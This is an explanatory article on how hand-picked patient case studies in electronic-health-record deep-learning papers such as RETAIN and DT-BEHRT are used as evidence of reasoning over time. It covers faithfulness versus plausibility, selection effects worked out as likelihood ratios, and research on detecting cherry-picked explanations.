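# Hand-picked patient case studies as evidence that clinical models reason over time

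## Patient-record models and what it would mean to reason over time

For about a decade, researchers have trained neural networks on electronic health records from hospitals and clinics to predict events such as death in hospital, an unplanned readmission, or a first diagnosis of heart failure. A paper that presents such a model normally reports its accuracy over thousands of patients. Many papers then add patient case studies of one or two people. Each case study shows a patient's record with the model's score and the entries it weighted most, and explains why the model gave that score. Papers usually use case studies to support the claim that the model follows a disease over time as a doctor would, which accuracy figures don't settle.

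### From a record to a risk score

Electronic health records contain many kinds of data besides diagnoses. *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* (Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues, 2018) used records from two US academic hospitals. These contained demographics, orders, diagnoses, procedures, drugs, laboratory values, vital signs and nursing entries, and one hospital's records also included the free text of clinical notes. At the time of admission, a patient's record already held an average of 137,882 separate data points.

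Diagnoses enter the record as codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a standard list. In its ninth revision, 250.4 stands for diabetes with renal manifestations, and 250.42 narrows that to uncontrolled diabetes of type II or unspecified type. Hospitals typically generate billing codes after discharge, so a code shows what somebody wrote down and when, which can differ from what the patient had and when. A visit is one contact with the health system, and most models treat it as a bundle of codes with a shared date. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) used records from 263,683 patients of Sutter Health, a US health system, who averaged 54 visits each and about three codes per visit. A patient's trajectory is the sequence of their recorded events over time.

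A sequence model is a neural network that takes a trajectory as input. It first replaces each code with a list of numbers, called an embedding, then combines the embeddings into one summary of the patient. A recurrent network does this visit by visit, carrying a running summary forward, while a transformer lets every entry draw on every other entry at once. A last layer converts the summary into a risk score between 0 and 1. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until the scores fit the outcomes of past patients as closely as possible. The transformer in *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes* (2026), for example, takes diagnosis codes grouped by visit, adds a special query token to the sequence, and uses that token's final state to predict opioid use disorder at the next visit.

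Models differ in how much information about timing they keep. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) applies the ETHOS pipeline to a large hospital dataset, replacing the original timestamps with tokens for the intervals between events. The median patient record becomes 337 tokens long, and the longest 221,352. *Sequence models reveal diagnosis accumulation pathways beyond comorbidity burden* (2026) uses a model of 7.4 million Austrian hospital patients that receives, with each visit, the time since the previous one. RETAIN, in its main form, used the order of visits but no dates.

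RETAIN's arithmetic is simple enough to write out, which was much of its appeal. Each visit j becomes a vector v_j, the sum of the embeddings of its codes. Two recurrent networks run backwards from the latest visit and produce a single weight α_j and a vector of weights β_j for every visit. The model then adds up the weighted visits:

c = Σ_j α_j (β_j ⊙ v_j)

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and a final layer turns c into the risk. Because v_j is a sum over codes, the total splits into one term for each code at each visit, which Choi and colleagues call the code's contribution. They compute it with α and β held fixed, although both depend on the codes in the record, so the contribution omits any effect a code has by shifting weight from one visit to another.

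### Plausible and faithful explanations

For each patient, a network computes attention weights, which are numbers that usually add up to one and set how much each visit or entry counts in the summary. Case studies typically show them as a heat map or highlighted text.

Attribution scores divide a prediction among its inputs, giving each code a positive or negative share. Some methods calculate these shares from the model's own arithmetic, as RETAIN does, while others delete or alter inputs and record how the output changes.

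Neither kind of picture guarantees that changing the highlighted entry would change the output. A picture that looks right to a clinician is plausible, but it is faithful only if it describes what actually drove the output. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) takes this distinction from the researchers Jacovi and Goldberg, who argued that only faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgement. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanation methods, calls for evaluating the two independently.

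A plausible explanation of a model's output can easily be unfaithful to how the model produced it. Suppose a model computes heart-failure risk from age and the number of past visits, but the display highlights a heart-valve diagnosis. A cardiologist would find that explanation plausible, but it would be false. A display that highlighted the hour of a blood test might look absurd and still be accurate. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) measured how often the reasons cited by language models drove their answers to clinical questions. Of 156 symptoms that the models cited, 19.2% drove the answer, as did 31.8% of 170 anatomical concepts. These percentages apply to written reasons, not to heat maps of health records, but they make it hard to assume by default that a sensible-looking reason is faithful.

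### Four claims inside "longitudinal reasoning"

Clinicians, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models*, describe them, infer a patient's present condition from history, measurements and images, and revise it as the disease progresses and treatments take effect. Longitudinal reasoning is the corresponding ability in a model: using how a patient's state changed over time, and not only which facts are on record or what the last visit contains. A sentence such as "the model captures disease progression" can assert any of four things. The model may use:

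1. earlier visits;
2. their order;
3. the time between them;
4. change over time in the clinically right direction.

Each needs its own evidence, because for each there is a simple model that predicts well without satisfying it.

For claim 1, the relevant comparison is with a model confined to the latest data. Rajkomar and colleagues built one to predict death in hospital, using logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum to a probability, on the most recent vital signs and laboratory values. Its AUC was 0.85 at one hospital and 0.86 at the other. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than one who does not; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.) The deep learning models reached 0.95 and 0.93, but they also used thousands of other kinds of entry, so the gap does not measure the value of history. For predicting a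 laboratory result, the latest value can be very hard to beat. *One Loss to Rule Them All* (2026) uses the patient's last result on the same test as its baseline, citing earlier work in which that result alone predicted better than both general-purpose record models and GPT-4o.

A tally of codes is enough to refute claim 2. It records that a patient has diabetes, kidney disease and eleven prescriptions for a diuretic, but not which came first. *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model* (2026) uses such a tally as its baseline, with 1,932 features made up of code counts, sex and age. In the RETAIN experiments on predicting heart failure, logistic regression on code counts had an AUC of 0.79, a small neural network on the same counts had 0.83, and RETAIN had 0.87. Combining the counts more flexibly, without any information about order, therefore achieves nearly half of RETAIN's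 advantage over the regression.

More recent comparisons give mixed results. In *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), a transformer on sequences of blood results outperformed two non-sequential models on six of eight outcomes, by as much as 0.11 in AUC, and matched the better of them on the other two, metastatic disease and kidney disease. In *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (2026), static models, which ignore the order of events, beat the sequence model, even though the sequence model did use that order (scrambling it lowered the model's AUC).

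RETAIN is the counterexample for claim 3. It had no dates, so a week between two visits and a year between them were the same input, yet it still reached an AUC of 0.87. When Choi and colleagues added the logarithm of the number of days since the first visit, the AUC rose by 0.003, well below the reported standard deviation of 0.008. The interval can be decisive for a doctor, since a marker of kidney damage that doubles in two days is an emergency, while the same doubling over ten years calls for a different response.

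Claim 4 comes closest to what a clinician would call reasoning, but a model can imitate it by relying on doctors' judgements. The models in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* used only administrative data from 42.9 million admissions: demographics, information available at admission, and first-day charges. They reached an AUC of 0.89 for death in hospital, close to published results from full records. A doctor who sees a patient deteriorating orders more tests and more intensive care, so the charges reflect the doctor's judgement. The model could not work out from such data whether the patient's blood pressure had fallen.

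Interpreting the direction of a change correctly is a separate requirement. Creatinine, a blood marker that rises as the kidneys fail, might go from 1.0 to 1.5 to 2.2 in one patient and from 2.2 to 1.5 to 1.0 in another. A model that uses only the highest value gives both patients the same score. A model that responds to the change but treats the fall as worse than the rise would satisfy the first three claims but fail the fourth.

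### How the patient case study became a habit

Choi and colleagues trained RETAIN on codes from the 18 months before a fixed date. On that date, 3,884 of the patients were diagnosed with heart failure, and 28,903 matched patients were not. To evaluate interpretability, they chose one heart-failure patient from the test set. This patient had skin complaints for some time, including a benign growth and the removal of a lesion, then an irregular heartbeat, heart valve disease and coronary atherosclerosis, and then heart failure. Their display showed the early skin codes contributing little and the recent heart codes contributing a great deal. They wrote that RETAIN "properly puts much attention to the HF-related codes".

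The RETAIN paper also tests altered versions of the patient's record, which makes it a better case study than a heat map alone. When the visits were put in reverse order, the patient's predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 9.0%. When two heart drugs were added to the original record, it fell to 21.7%. The order of visits therefore affected the output for this one patient, but the test doesn't show why. A network that simply favours late visits would respond in the same way, because reversing the record puts the skin complaints last. The paper describes RETAIN as digesting the sequence "correctly", but that judgement rests only on plausibility, because nobody knows the true risk of a patient whose history ran backwards.

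The machine-learning conference NeurIPS published its reviews of *RETAIN* (2016), and their objections still hold up. One reviewer noted that the figure involved a single person. Another called the evidence for interpretability "only anecdotes" and suspected that data from after the diagnosis had leaked into the input: "Finding that HF codes predict heart failure is not a clinically meaningful model." A third observed that selecting an 18-month window before a diagnosis requires already knowing its date, and that the comparison with logistic regression was unfair because there are standard ways to give such a model temporal information.

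The published paper addresses part of the complaint about leakage. The highlighted codes are for heart conditions other than heart failure, and the input window precedes the date of diagnosis. But when a patient's first heart-failure code came more than 12 months before the second, the selection rules started counting from the second, so the first could still fall inside the 18-month window. Even without a leak, a model that counts diagnoses could pick out valve disease and atherosclerosis as signs of coming heart failure, so the display is consistent with both that kind of model and one that follows the disease.

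Two years later, Rajkomar and colleagues brought the practice to a much larger audience. They studied 216,221 hospitalisations and illustrated their models with one patient, a woman with metastatic breast cancer who had fluid and infection around the lungs. Twenty-four hours after admission, the deep learning model estimated her risk of death at 19.9%, and the simpler comparison model estimated it at 9.3%. She died ten days after admission. The figure highlighted the fluid and infection in her notes, her antibiotics, a nursing score for pressure ulcers, and "pleurx", the trade name of a small chest tube. The team argued that a clinician would also use these data points.

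The highlighting came from different models than the ones whose accuracy the paper reports. The reported figures belong to an ensemble that combines the outputs of a recurrent network, an attention-based network and a large set of yes-or-no rules. For the picture, the researchers trained a separate attention-based network on each type of data, such as notes or nursing entries, and marked what each one attended to. They disclosed this and called it a common technique for handling information that appears in several places. Even so, the highlighted words in the notes show only what a network gave weight to when it had no access to the drug orders or nursing entries.

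*Scalable and accurate deep learning for electronic health records* (2018), a preprint, gives technical details that further weaken the figure as evidence of reasoning over time. In the attention-based design, an entry's weight depends on what the entry is and how long ago it occurred, and the weights sum to one. No term compares a reading with the previous reading of the same kind. The rule-based design did have explicit rules for change, including how fast a laboratory value rose or fell, but the figure shows nothing from that design. The close-up also covers only the data immediately before the prediction, so the figure gives little support even to claim 1.

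Rajkomar and colleagues called the case a proof of concept and asked for research on whether the method would apply to all predictions. Later accounts repeated the case but left out some of the caveats. In a post for Google, *Deep Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Rajkomar and Oren (2018) again called the example a proof of concept, but they did not mention the separate models. They wrote that the highlighted items "make sense clinically", which is a claim about plausibility. The Star's *Google is training machines to predict when a patient will die* (2018) opened with the same woman and attributed the 9.3% to "the hospital's computers", although it came from a comparison model that the researchers had built. The article treated her death as proof that Google's estimate was better, but a single death is compatible with either estimate.

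Later papers made similar claims for different architectures. *BEHRT* (Li, 2019) applied a transformer to the records of nearly 1.6 million people and offered "a personalised view of disease trajectories through its attention mechanism". *DT-BEHRT* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes patient representations that align with clinicians' own reasoning about disease. RETAIN still serves as the interpretable comparison model in *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026). Recent reviews cited in *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* found a surge in the use of explanation methods on health records but a lack of rigorous tests of them. Saying that a model reasons over time may mean that it uses earlier visits, their order or the time between them, or that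 its output changes in the right direction, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

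## A published patient case examined line by line

The 2026 DT-BEHRT paper states directly in a case study that two of the model's modules "mirror physicians' reasoning" by focusing on groups of diseases and how they progress. Such wording is common. For example, *Chain-of-Influence* (2025), which presents another attention-based model, describes RETAIN's backward pass through a patient's visits as mimicking clinical reasoning. The DT-BEHRT paper describes the model's architecture, training and data in enough detail for a reader to check the case sentence by sentence and consider what else could have produced each observation.

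### How DT-BEHRT works

DT-BEHRT takes as input the codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory tests from a patient's hospital visits. A transformer processes all the codes together, each labeled with its type and visit number. The case study concerns three further modules, which the paper abbreviates as DA, DP and PR.

The DA module groups diagnoses by chapter of the ICD-9 code list, such as 390–459 for the circulatory system and 460–519 for the respiratory system. When a record has enough different codes from one chapter (three, in the paper's example), the model adds a token that collects information from those codes.

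The DP module handles progression by building a graph with one node for each visit, linked to nodes for that visit's diagnoses. The links between visits run forward in time, so information from an earlier visit can reach the node of a later one.

The PR module uses attention weights to combine the outputs of the other parts into a summary of the patient. In the case study, the model used this summary to predict which of 18 conditions the patient would have at their next hospital visit within 12 months.

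### The 59-year-old man

The patient comes from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from one Boston hospital. He was 59 and had three visits on record. At his next visit, his diagnoses included chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), congestive heart failure, pneumonia and another lower respiratory disease. The developers knew these diagnoses when they wrote their account, so they could look for highlighted codes that fitted the diagnoses. They don't report the probability the model gave any of the four, so a reader can't tell from this case whether the model's predictions for this man were any good.

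The account's first claim is that the DA module captured the relevance of his existing respiratory conditions. But the developers built the focus on disease groups into the model by masking each chapter token so that it can draw only on itself and on diagnosis codes from its own chapter. A respiratory token will therefore focus on respiratory codes in every patient, even before any training and even when the model's prediction is wrong. Pre-training reinforces the grouping, because one of the tasks is to predict the chapters of a patient's hidden diagnoses.

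The model does learn how to distribute attention within a chapter. For this man, it gave more weight to codes 496 (chronic airway obstruction) and 491.21 (obstructive chronic bronchitis with an acute exacerbation) than to 511.9 (fluid around the lung) and 518.0 (collapse of lung tissue). The developers interpret this as favouring lasting conditions over short-term complications. But both favoured codes are for COPD, one of the conditions the model had to predict. COPD is chronic, so a patient who has it at one visit will probably have it at the next, and a tally of past codes would be enough to predict it.

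The paper's results over all patients fit this simpler explanation. They are reported as AUPRC, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. A perfect model scores 100, and guessing scores about the percentage of patients who have the condition. In MIMIC-IV, COPD and pneumonia are about equally common, at 4.6% and 4.2% of cases. DT-BEHRT scored 52 on COPD but only 12 on pneumonia, which is usually a new illness each time it occurs. The two comparison models' scores were close to DT-BEHRT's on both conditions.

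A clinician could also object to the low weight on fluid around the lung, since heart failure is a common cause of such fluid and was among the man's next diagnoses. If the weight had been high, the developers could have presented the fluid as an early sign of heart failure. The attention weight could not have reflected that connection, because the mask blocks the respiratory token from using the man's heart codes. Either pattern of attention would have looked plausible, so the plausibility of the one that occurred is weak evidence.

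### From a bypass to the disease it treats

In the next sentence, which is the most directly about time, the developers say that the DP module highlighted a cardiovascular progression from V45.81 at the first visit to 414.00 at the next two, "forming a clinically coherent trajectory".

CDC's *ICD-9-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2011) lists V45.81 as "Aortocoronary bypass status". It is a status code, a type that can record the remaining effects of a past disease or treatment. The man had therefore already had bypass surgery when the hospital recorded his first visit. Code 414.00 means coronary atherosclerosis, a build-up of plaque in the heart's arteries, without specifying whether the affected vessel is the patient's own or a graft.

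Surgeons perform bypasses on people with severe coronary heart disease, according to *Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting*, a US government guide for patients. The man's disease therefore came before his operation, but the highlighted sequence lists the operation first. That is the order in which the codes entered the record and cannot be the order in which he became ill.

The two codes could even describe a condition that hadn't changed. AHA Coding Clinic's *Corrections* (2004), advice for hospital coders, gives 414.00 as the appropriate code for a patient with a history of coronary disease who has had a bypass. Coders could correctly have used both codes for this man at any of his three visits.

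Codes can differ between visits because of how hospitals assign them. According to the documentation for MIMIC's *diagnoses_icd* table, trained staff assign the codes after reading the signed clinical notes. The numbering of diagnoses within a stay roughly reflects their importance, not the order in which they occurred. One coder may have recorded the old operation and another the underlying disease. The man's arteries may also have got worse between visits, but these two codes don't show that.

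The DA module also can't represent the link between a bypass and coronary disease, though a doctor would readily group the two. V45.81 belongs to the supplementary V chapter and 414.00 to the circulatory chapter, so no single chapter token can draw on both.

### Why the latest visit gets the most attention

The final observation is that the PR module gave its largest weight to the DP token of the latest visit. The developers take this as a sign that the model "effectively leveraged temporal disease progression patterns". But a model that ignored everything before the latest visit would also give that visit the most weight, so this result is what one would expect if claim 1, that the model uses earlier visits, were false.

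The developers could reply that links in the DP graph run forward, so the last visit's token may contain information from the first two, and attention to it could be an indirect way of using them. But the token also contains information from the last visit's own diagnoses, and a single attention weight can't show how much came from each. The attention inside the DP graph would be more informative, but the published figure omits self-loops, which are a node's attention weights on itself. A large self-loop weight at the last visit's node would have been the clearest sign that the node kept nearly all of its own content and took almost nothing from the earlier visits.

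Pre-training gives another reason for the same pattern. In the pre-training task of predicting the chapters of hidden diagnoses, the model uses only the transformer's overall summary and the DP token of the last visit. Training therefore makes that token a useful summary for every patient, whether their disease is progressing, stable or improving. This might well lead the model to store some history there, which would support claim 1. But then high attention to the token would be a general feature of DT-BEHRT and only weak evidence about this man's disease.

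### The second patient, and the patients not shown

An appendix presents another patient, whose next diagnoses included disorders of heart rhythm, fluids and blood fats, gastrointestinal bleeding, and septicaemia. Attention to the DP tokens rose from visit to visit. The developers concluded that the model had captured the "worsening trajectory of renal failure and its associated complications".

The rise in attention has the same problem as the first patient's latest visit. If attention rises over time in most patients, it will also rise in those who are getting worse. The obvious check is a patient whose kidneys recovered, but the paper doesn't show one. If attention rose for such a patient too, it would be tracking the visit number rather than the state of the kidneys.

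The link to the kidneys also depends on the developers' interpretation. In the PR module, the codes with higher attention came from the endocrine and metabolic chapter, but ICD-9 puts kidney failure in the genitourinary chapter. The developers connect the two by describing the metabolic disorders as "likely secondary to renal failure", which is medically reasonable, but the attention weights don't show this. Here too, a simpler explanation is that two of the conditions the model had to predict, the disorders of fluids and of blood fats, belong to the metabolic chapter.

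These are two patients from a cohort of 60,709. Neither the main text nor the appendix explains how the developers chose them, and the strength of a good-looking case as evidence depends heavily on how many others they could have shown. The two are certainly unusual in having three or more visits. Patients in the cohort averaged 1.39 visits, or 0.39 beyond the first. Anyone with three or more visits has at least two beyond the first, so at most 0.39 / 2, or about 20%, of the patients can have had that many. A patient with one visit has no trajectory between visits to highlight, and the developers acknowledge among their limitations that a substantial portion of patients have a graph with no links over time.

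### What the results over all patients add

The paper's systematic results are better evidence than its two cases. The table shows macro-AUPRC, the unweighted average of AUPRC over the 18 conditions, for DT-BEHRT and for the better of two earlier models, ExBEHRT and HEART. MIMIC-III is an older database from the same hospital.

| Database | Patients | DT-BEHRT | Better earlier model | Difference |
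|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | All | 43.45 | 43.22 | 0.23 |
| MIMIC-III | Three or more visits | 48.15 | 43.61 | 4.54 |
| MIMIC-IV | All | 44.57 | 43.45 | 1.12 |
| MIMIC-IV | Three or more visits | 47.23 | 44.18 | 3.05 |

In both databases, DT-BEHRT's lead is small over all patients and clearly larger among those with longer histories. We would expect this pattern from a model that makes better use of earlier visits, so it gives some support to claim 1. It is the paper's best evidence for reasoning over time, and it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of patient.

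Still, the larger lead may come from grouping diagnoses and not from following them over time. Patients with more visits have more codes, and the DA module adds a chapter token only when a chapter has enough different codes, so longer records give the model more of these tokens. Some of the scores are also unstable. On acute cerebrovascular disease in MIMIC-III, DT-BEHRT scored 17.74 among patients with three or more visits, with a standard deviation of 33.72 over five training runs, while HEART scored 3.82. That one condition accounts for about 0.8 of the 4.54 points.

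DT-BEHRT's results on single conditions are mixed. Among MIMIC-IV patients with three or more visits, it scored 87.03 on congestive heart failure, against 76.86 for the better of the two earlier models, and it led by 10 points on other lower respiratory disease. But on COPD, where the module's choice of codes is praised in the case study, it scored lowest of the three models, with 50.04 against 55.95 for ExBEHRT and 51.11 for HEART. These COPD scores vary enough between runs that DT-BEHRT may not be worse, but they are no evidence that its way of weighting respiratory codes helps.

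The developers also trained versions of the model with some parts missing (ablation), which is the most direct test of the DP module. Adding the DP module alone to a bare transformer raised the AUC for predicting readmission (multiplied by 100) from 79.42 to 79.98 on MIMIC-III and from 70.15 to 70.48 on MIMIC-IV. The MIMIC-IV gain is well below the bare transformer's standard deviation of 0.84 between runs. Adding a simple version of the DA module alone raised the MIMIC-IV AUC more, to 71.45.

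The best of six earlier models scored 77.68 on MIMIC-III and 68.93 on MIMIC-IV, while the complete DT-BEHRT scored 80.30 and 72.08. About two-thirds of this lead on MIMIC-III, and two-fifths on MIMIC-IV, came from the bare transformer, without pre-training or the two modules (DA and DP) that the developers compare to physicians' reasoning.

These figures may understate the value of the DP module for two reasons. First, many patients had only one visit, so the module had nothing to link, and an average over all patients will understate any benefit to the rest. Second, the modules may work better after pre-training. Adding DA and DP together to a version pre-trained on hidden codes raised the readmission AUC by 0.59 on MIMIC-III and 1.18 on MIMIC-IV. But the paper has no ablation of the DP module alone in a pre-trained model. It also has no ablation restricted to patients with three or more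 visits, which would have been the most useful test.

DT-BEHRT also did best at predicting readmission in every MIMIC-III subgroup its developers examined, including people with diabetes, heart failure and cancer. This is good evidence that its accuracy isn't confined to one disease. But the subgroups differ in which diseases people have, so the comparison doesn't test whether the model uses information about how those diseases changed over time.

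The results on death in hospital have a more basic problem, which is that the diagnosis codes given to the model can reveal the outcome. DT-BEHRT's AUC on MIMIC-IV was 0.9621. But staff assign these codes after discharge, and for a patient with a single visit, the model must predict whether the patient died during that visit from that visit's codes alone. Using only MIMIC's diagnosis codes, Ramadan and Liu (2025) predicted death during the same admission with a logistic regression that had an AUC of 0.976. Brain death and cardiac arrest were among its most important codes. They also found this flaw in 37 of the 92 studies they reviewed that used MIMIC to predict outcomes of the current admission. A high score on this task can't support any of the four claims.

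The ablation is weak evidence for claim 2, that the model uses the order of visits. The DP links follow that order, but adding the module also gives the model more parameters and another route to the diagnoses. Scrambling the visits would separate these effects, but the developers don't report doing so.

Claim 3, about the time between visits, looks doubtful from the inputs alone. The model receives each visit's number and the patient's age, which the developers sort into 20 bins. Each bin covers several years, so the inputs usually don't distinguish a gap of one week from a gap of ten months. None of the experiments addresses claim 4, that the output changes in the clinically right direction when a patient gets better or worse.

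### The same kind of case in another paper

Mu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EHRWorld*, use a patient in much the same way for a very different model, a language model that simulates a hospital stay. At each step, the model receives doctors' orders, such as blood tests and drugs, and generates the test results. The case study follows a 69-year-old with a narrowed artery in the left leg. It colours each predicted value by its error: up to 10% is "precise", 10–20% is "acceptable" and anything more is a "deviation". Most of the largest version's predictions were precise. The team concluded that the case demonstrates an ability to "maintain state consistency over time". They had 579 test stays to choose from and do not say how they chose this one.

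A model's errors can be small simply because many blood values barely change. Normal chloride, for example, runs from roughly 96 to 106 millimoles per litre, so a program that printed 101 every time would count as precise for any patient in that range. Mu and colleagues compare EHRWorld with 16 other language models, but not with a program that always gives a typical value. EHRWorld also receives the diagnoses from the patient's discharge summary at the first step, though the doctors may have needed the whole stay to reach them.

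As with DT-BEHRT, the systematic results are more convincing than the patient case. When the models had to build on their own earlier predictions for a whole stay, 71.6% of EHRWorld's numerical values fell within 25% of the true value, compared with 68.1% for the best other model. For values that had changed by more than half since the previous reading, EHRWorld's figure was still 69.7%. This comes much closer to testing whether the model follows a patient's changing state. But a sharp return to normal also counts as a large change, and a program that always predicted normal values would get those right.

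## How choosing the patients changes what a case can prove

DT-BEHRT and EHRWorld present patient cases that look good, but neither paper reports how the cases were found. The same cases can be strong evidence of longitudinal reasoning or almost none, depending on how many others the papers could have presented instead.

### What two persuasive cases are worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence was equally likely either way, so it gives no reason to change one's mind. The odds of the first hypothesis after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio.

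Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's display looks persuasive for 60% of patients if the model reasons over time, and for 2% if it doesn't. If the developers draw one patient at random and the display is persuasive, the result favours reasoning by 0.60 / 0.02, or 30 to 1. Two such patients favour it by 30 × 30, or 900 to 1. Someone who started at odds of 10 to 1 against reasoning should now put them at 90 to 1 in favour.

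Now suppose the developers looked through 20 patients and published two persuasive displays. Readers then know only that at least two of the 20 were persuasive. If the model reasons over time, this was practically certain to happen. If it doesn't, the probability is

1 − 0.98^20 − 20 × 0.02 × 0.98^19 ≈ 0.06

The two subtracted terms are the chances of finding no persuasive display and of finding exactly one. The ratio is now about 17 to 1, so the person who started at 10 to 1 against ends up at only 1.7 to 1 in favour.

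The same calculation for other numbers of patients gives:

| Patients looked through | Chance of at least two persuasive displays if the model reasons over time | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 0.04% | 900 |
| 5 | 91% | 0.4% | about 240 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 1.6% | 62 |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 6% | 17 |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 26% | 3.8 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 60% | 1.7 |
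| 5,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 1 |

Among 5,000 patients, a model that doesn't reason over time would still produce about 100 persuasive displays. The developers would have found two to publish whether or not their model reasons over time, so those two are almost no evidence that it does.

The economics paper *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) models a more general form of this problem. A sender has N pieces of genuine evidence and can show a reader only K of them. The sender wants the reader to believe the best, so shows the K most favourable pieces. If K stays fixed while N grows, the link between the truth and the reader's conclusion weakens and eventually disappears, even though every piece of evidence is real.

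The 17 to 1 figure also depends on readers knowing nothing about the other 18 patients. If those 18 unpublished displays were all unpersuasive, the full set of 20 would favour the opposite conclusion by about 11,000 to 1, because a model that reasons over time should have produced about 12 persuasive displays rather than two.

Even for random patients, 900 to 1 is a best case, because it assumes that the patients' displays are independent once we know whether the model reasons over time. But a model's design can produce the same pattern in every patient, such as high attention to the latest visit. In the extreme case, the second patient adds no evidence and the ratio stays at 30 to 1.

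The 2% could also be far too low. If a model that doesn't reason over time gave persuasive displays for half of all patients, two random successes would favour reasoning by only 1.44 to 1. Developers can estimate this rate with a null comparison, in which they make the same display from a model or record that cannot contain the claimed reasoning.

### How innocent choices enlarge the pool

The selection pool is all the patients, model runs and displays that the developers could have chosen the published case from. It can be very large even when no one means to mislead, since developers naturally look for an example that readers will follow easily. An example chosen this way is useful for teaching but is unlikely to be representative of the pool.

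Many people choosing cases would start by keeping only patients for whom the model's prediction was correct. Suppose a model flags 100 people for heart failure, 40 of them develop it, and the display highlights old heart diagnoses in all 100. The highlighting will look insightful in the 40 and misguided in the other 60. A reader who sees only cases from the 40 can't tell that old heart diagnoses were also highlighted in the other 60.

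Long records are attractive for case studies because a patient with a single visit has no history to show. But longer records also contain more diagnoses that can be linked into a story. Li and colleagues report an average of about ten diagnoses per visit in MIMIC-IV, so a patient with two visits has about 100 pairs of an earlier and a later diagnosis, and a patient with three has about 300. Some of those pairs will probably resemble a textbook progression, whatever the model does.

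Choosing a familiar disease has a similar effect. Doctors know so many causes, complications and treatments of heart failure that a large share of the codes in an elderly patient's record will seem relevant to it. A disease with only one or two known early signs would be a harder test, because most highlighted codes would look wrong.

Developers can also choose among several displays for the same patient. A transformer usually has many attention heads, each of which computes its own attention weights. Suppose a model has 48 heads and doesn't reason over time, but each head independently has a 2% chance of looking right for a given patient. The chance that at least one looks right is 1 − 0.98^48, or 62%. A developer who can pick the head could then show a persuasive display for most patients, even if the patients were drawn at random.

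Real heads are not independent, and if they tend to look right for the same patients, the figure will be lower than 62%. But developers can choose from more than one model's heads, because they normally train a model several times from different random starting points. With five runs, the number Li and colleagues used, there are 240 displays per patient, and the same calculation gives 99%. Developers may also have tried several attribution methods, each with its own settings.

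Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, had already described this problem for neural networks in general. They argued that researchers too often assume, without testing, that an explanation method is faithful to the model and that the examples they show are representative of the phenomenon. They warned that looking through pictures can lead to cherry-picking "intentionally or unintentionally" and adds to what psychologists call researcher degrees of freedom, the many small decisions about data and analysis that can each bias a result.

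They also explained why showing that something exists is usually weak evidence. Their example is the claim that neurons responding to a particular feature are important to a network. Finding such neurons hardly supports the claim, because they might exist even if the network didn't need them. A better test is to disable them and check whether accuracy falls by a predicted amount. Likewise, with a large enough pool of patients, nearly any model would have at least one whose display follows the course of the disease.

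In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a method for explaining a model's output. One in three supported its method only with anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples. The review covers leading computer science conferences, not medicine in particular, so it doesn't give the rate for papers on health records.

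### An attempt to detect cherry-picking

In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) formally define cherry-picking and test whether an outsider could detect it. They study counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to a person's data that would have changed the model's decision. One person can have many valid such explanations, so the organisation that runs the model has to choose one to report.

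Their definition has three parts:

- **The candidates.** These are all the explanations that an allowed set of models and explanation methods could produce for the person.
- **The ranking.** A utility function scores each candidate, for example by how few facts it changes, and a fixed rule breaks ties.
- **The verdict.** An explanation is cherry-picked if it does not rank first.

The definition leaves out motive. All that counts is whether the reported explanation is the one that the ranking puts first.

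Hinns and colleagues illustrate cherry-picking with an imaginary bank whose model rejects a loan application from a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The bank prefers explanations that change as few facts as possible. The best explanation by that standard changes two: she would have got the loan if she had earned €3,000 more and been a man. Another changes three: she would have got it if she had earned €1,000 more, had a permanent job and been a year older. The bank is cherry-picking if it reports the second explanation to avoid revealing that gender affects its decisions.

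But the bank can hide this by changing its stated rule after it has seen the candidates. It could say that it prefers the smallest overall distance between the real applicant and the altered one, with every fact rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The bank's favourite explanation, which omits gender, then ranks first with a distance of 1.025, compared with 1.044 for the one that includes gender. Distance is a standard measure that many researchers would accept. Hinns and colleagues call this kind of concealment "omittance", in which the organisation withholds part of the procedure it used and discloses a respectable substitute.

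They then tried the trick on Adult, a real dataset of census records. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. A program called DiCE generated ten candidate explanations per person, using ten random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices). The simulated provider avoided any explanation that changed a person's sex, marital status or family relationship. An auditor with the full code checked whether the reported explanations ranked first under the provider's stated rule.

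The auditor caught the deception within the first ten people when the provider claimed to minimise distance, because some of the reported explanations were clearly not the closest. When the provider instead claimed to change as few facts as possible, the auditor found no evidence of deception in the first ten people. Many explanations change the same number of facts, so one that avoided the sensitive facts often tied with the best. The auditor had to check the first 100 people to find eight whose reported explanation was worse than an available alternative.

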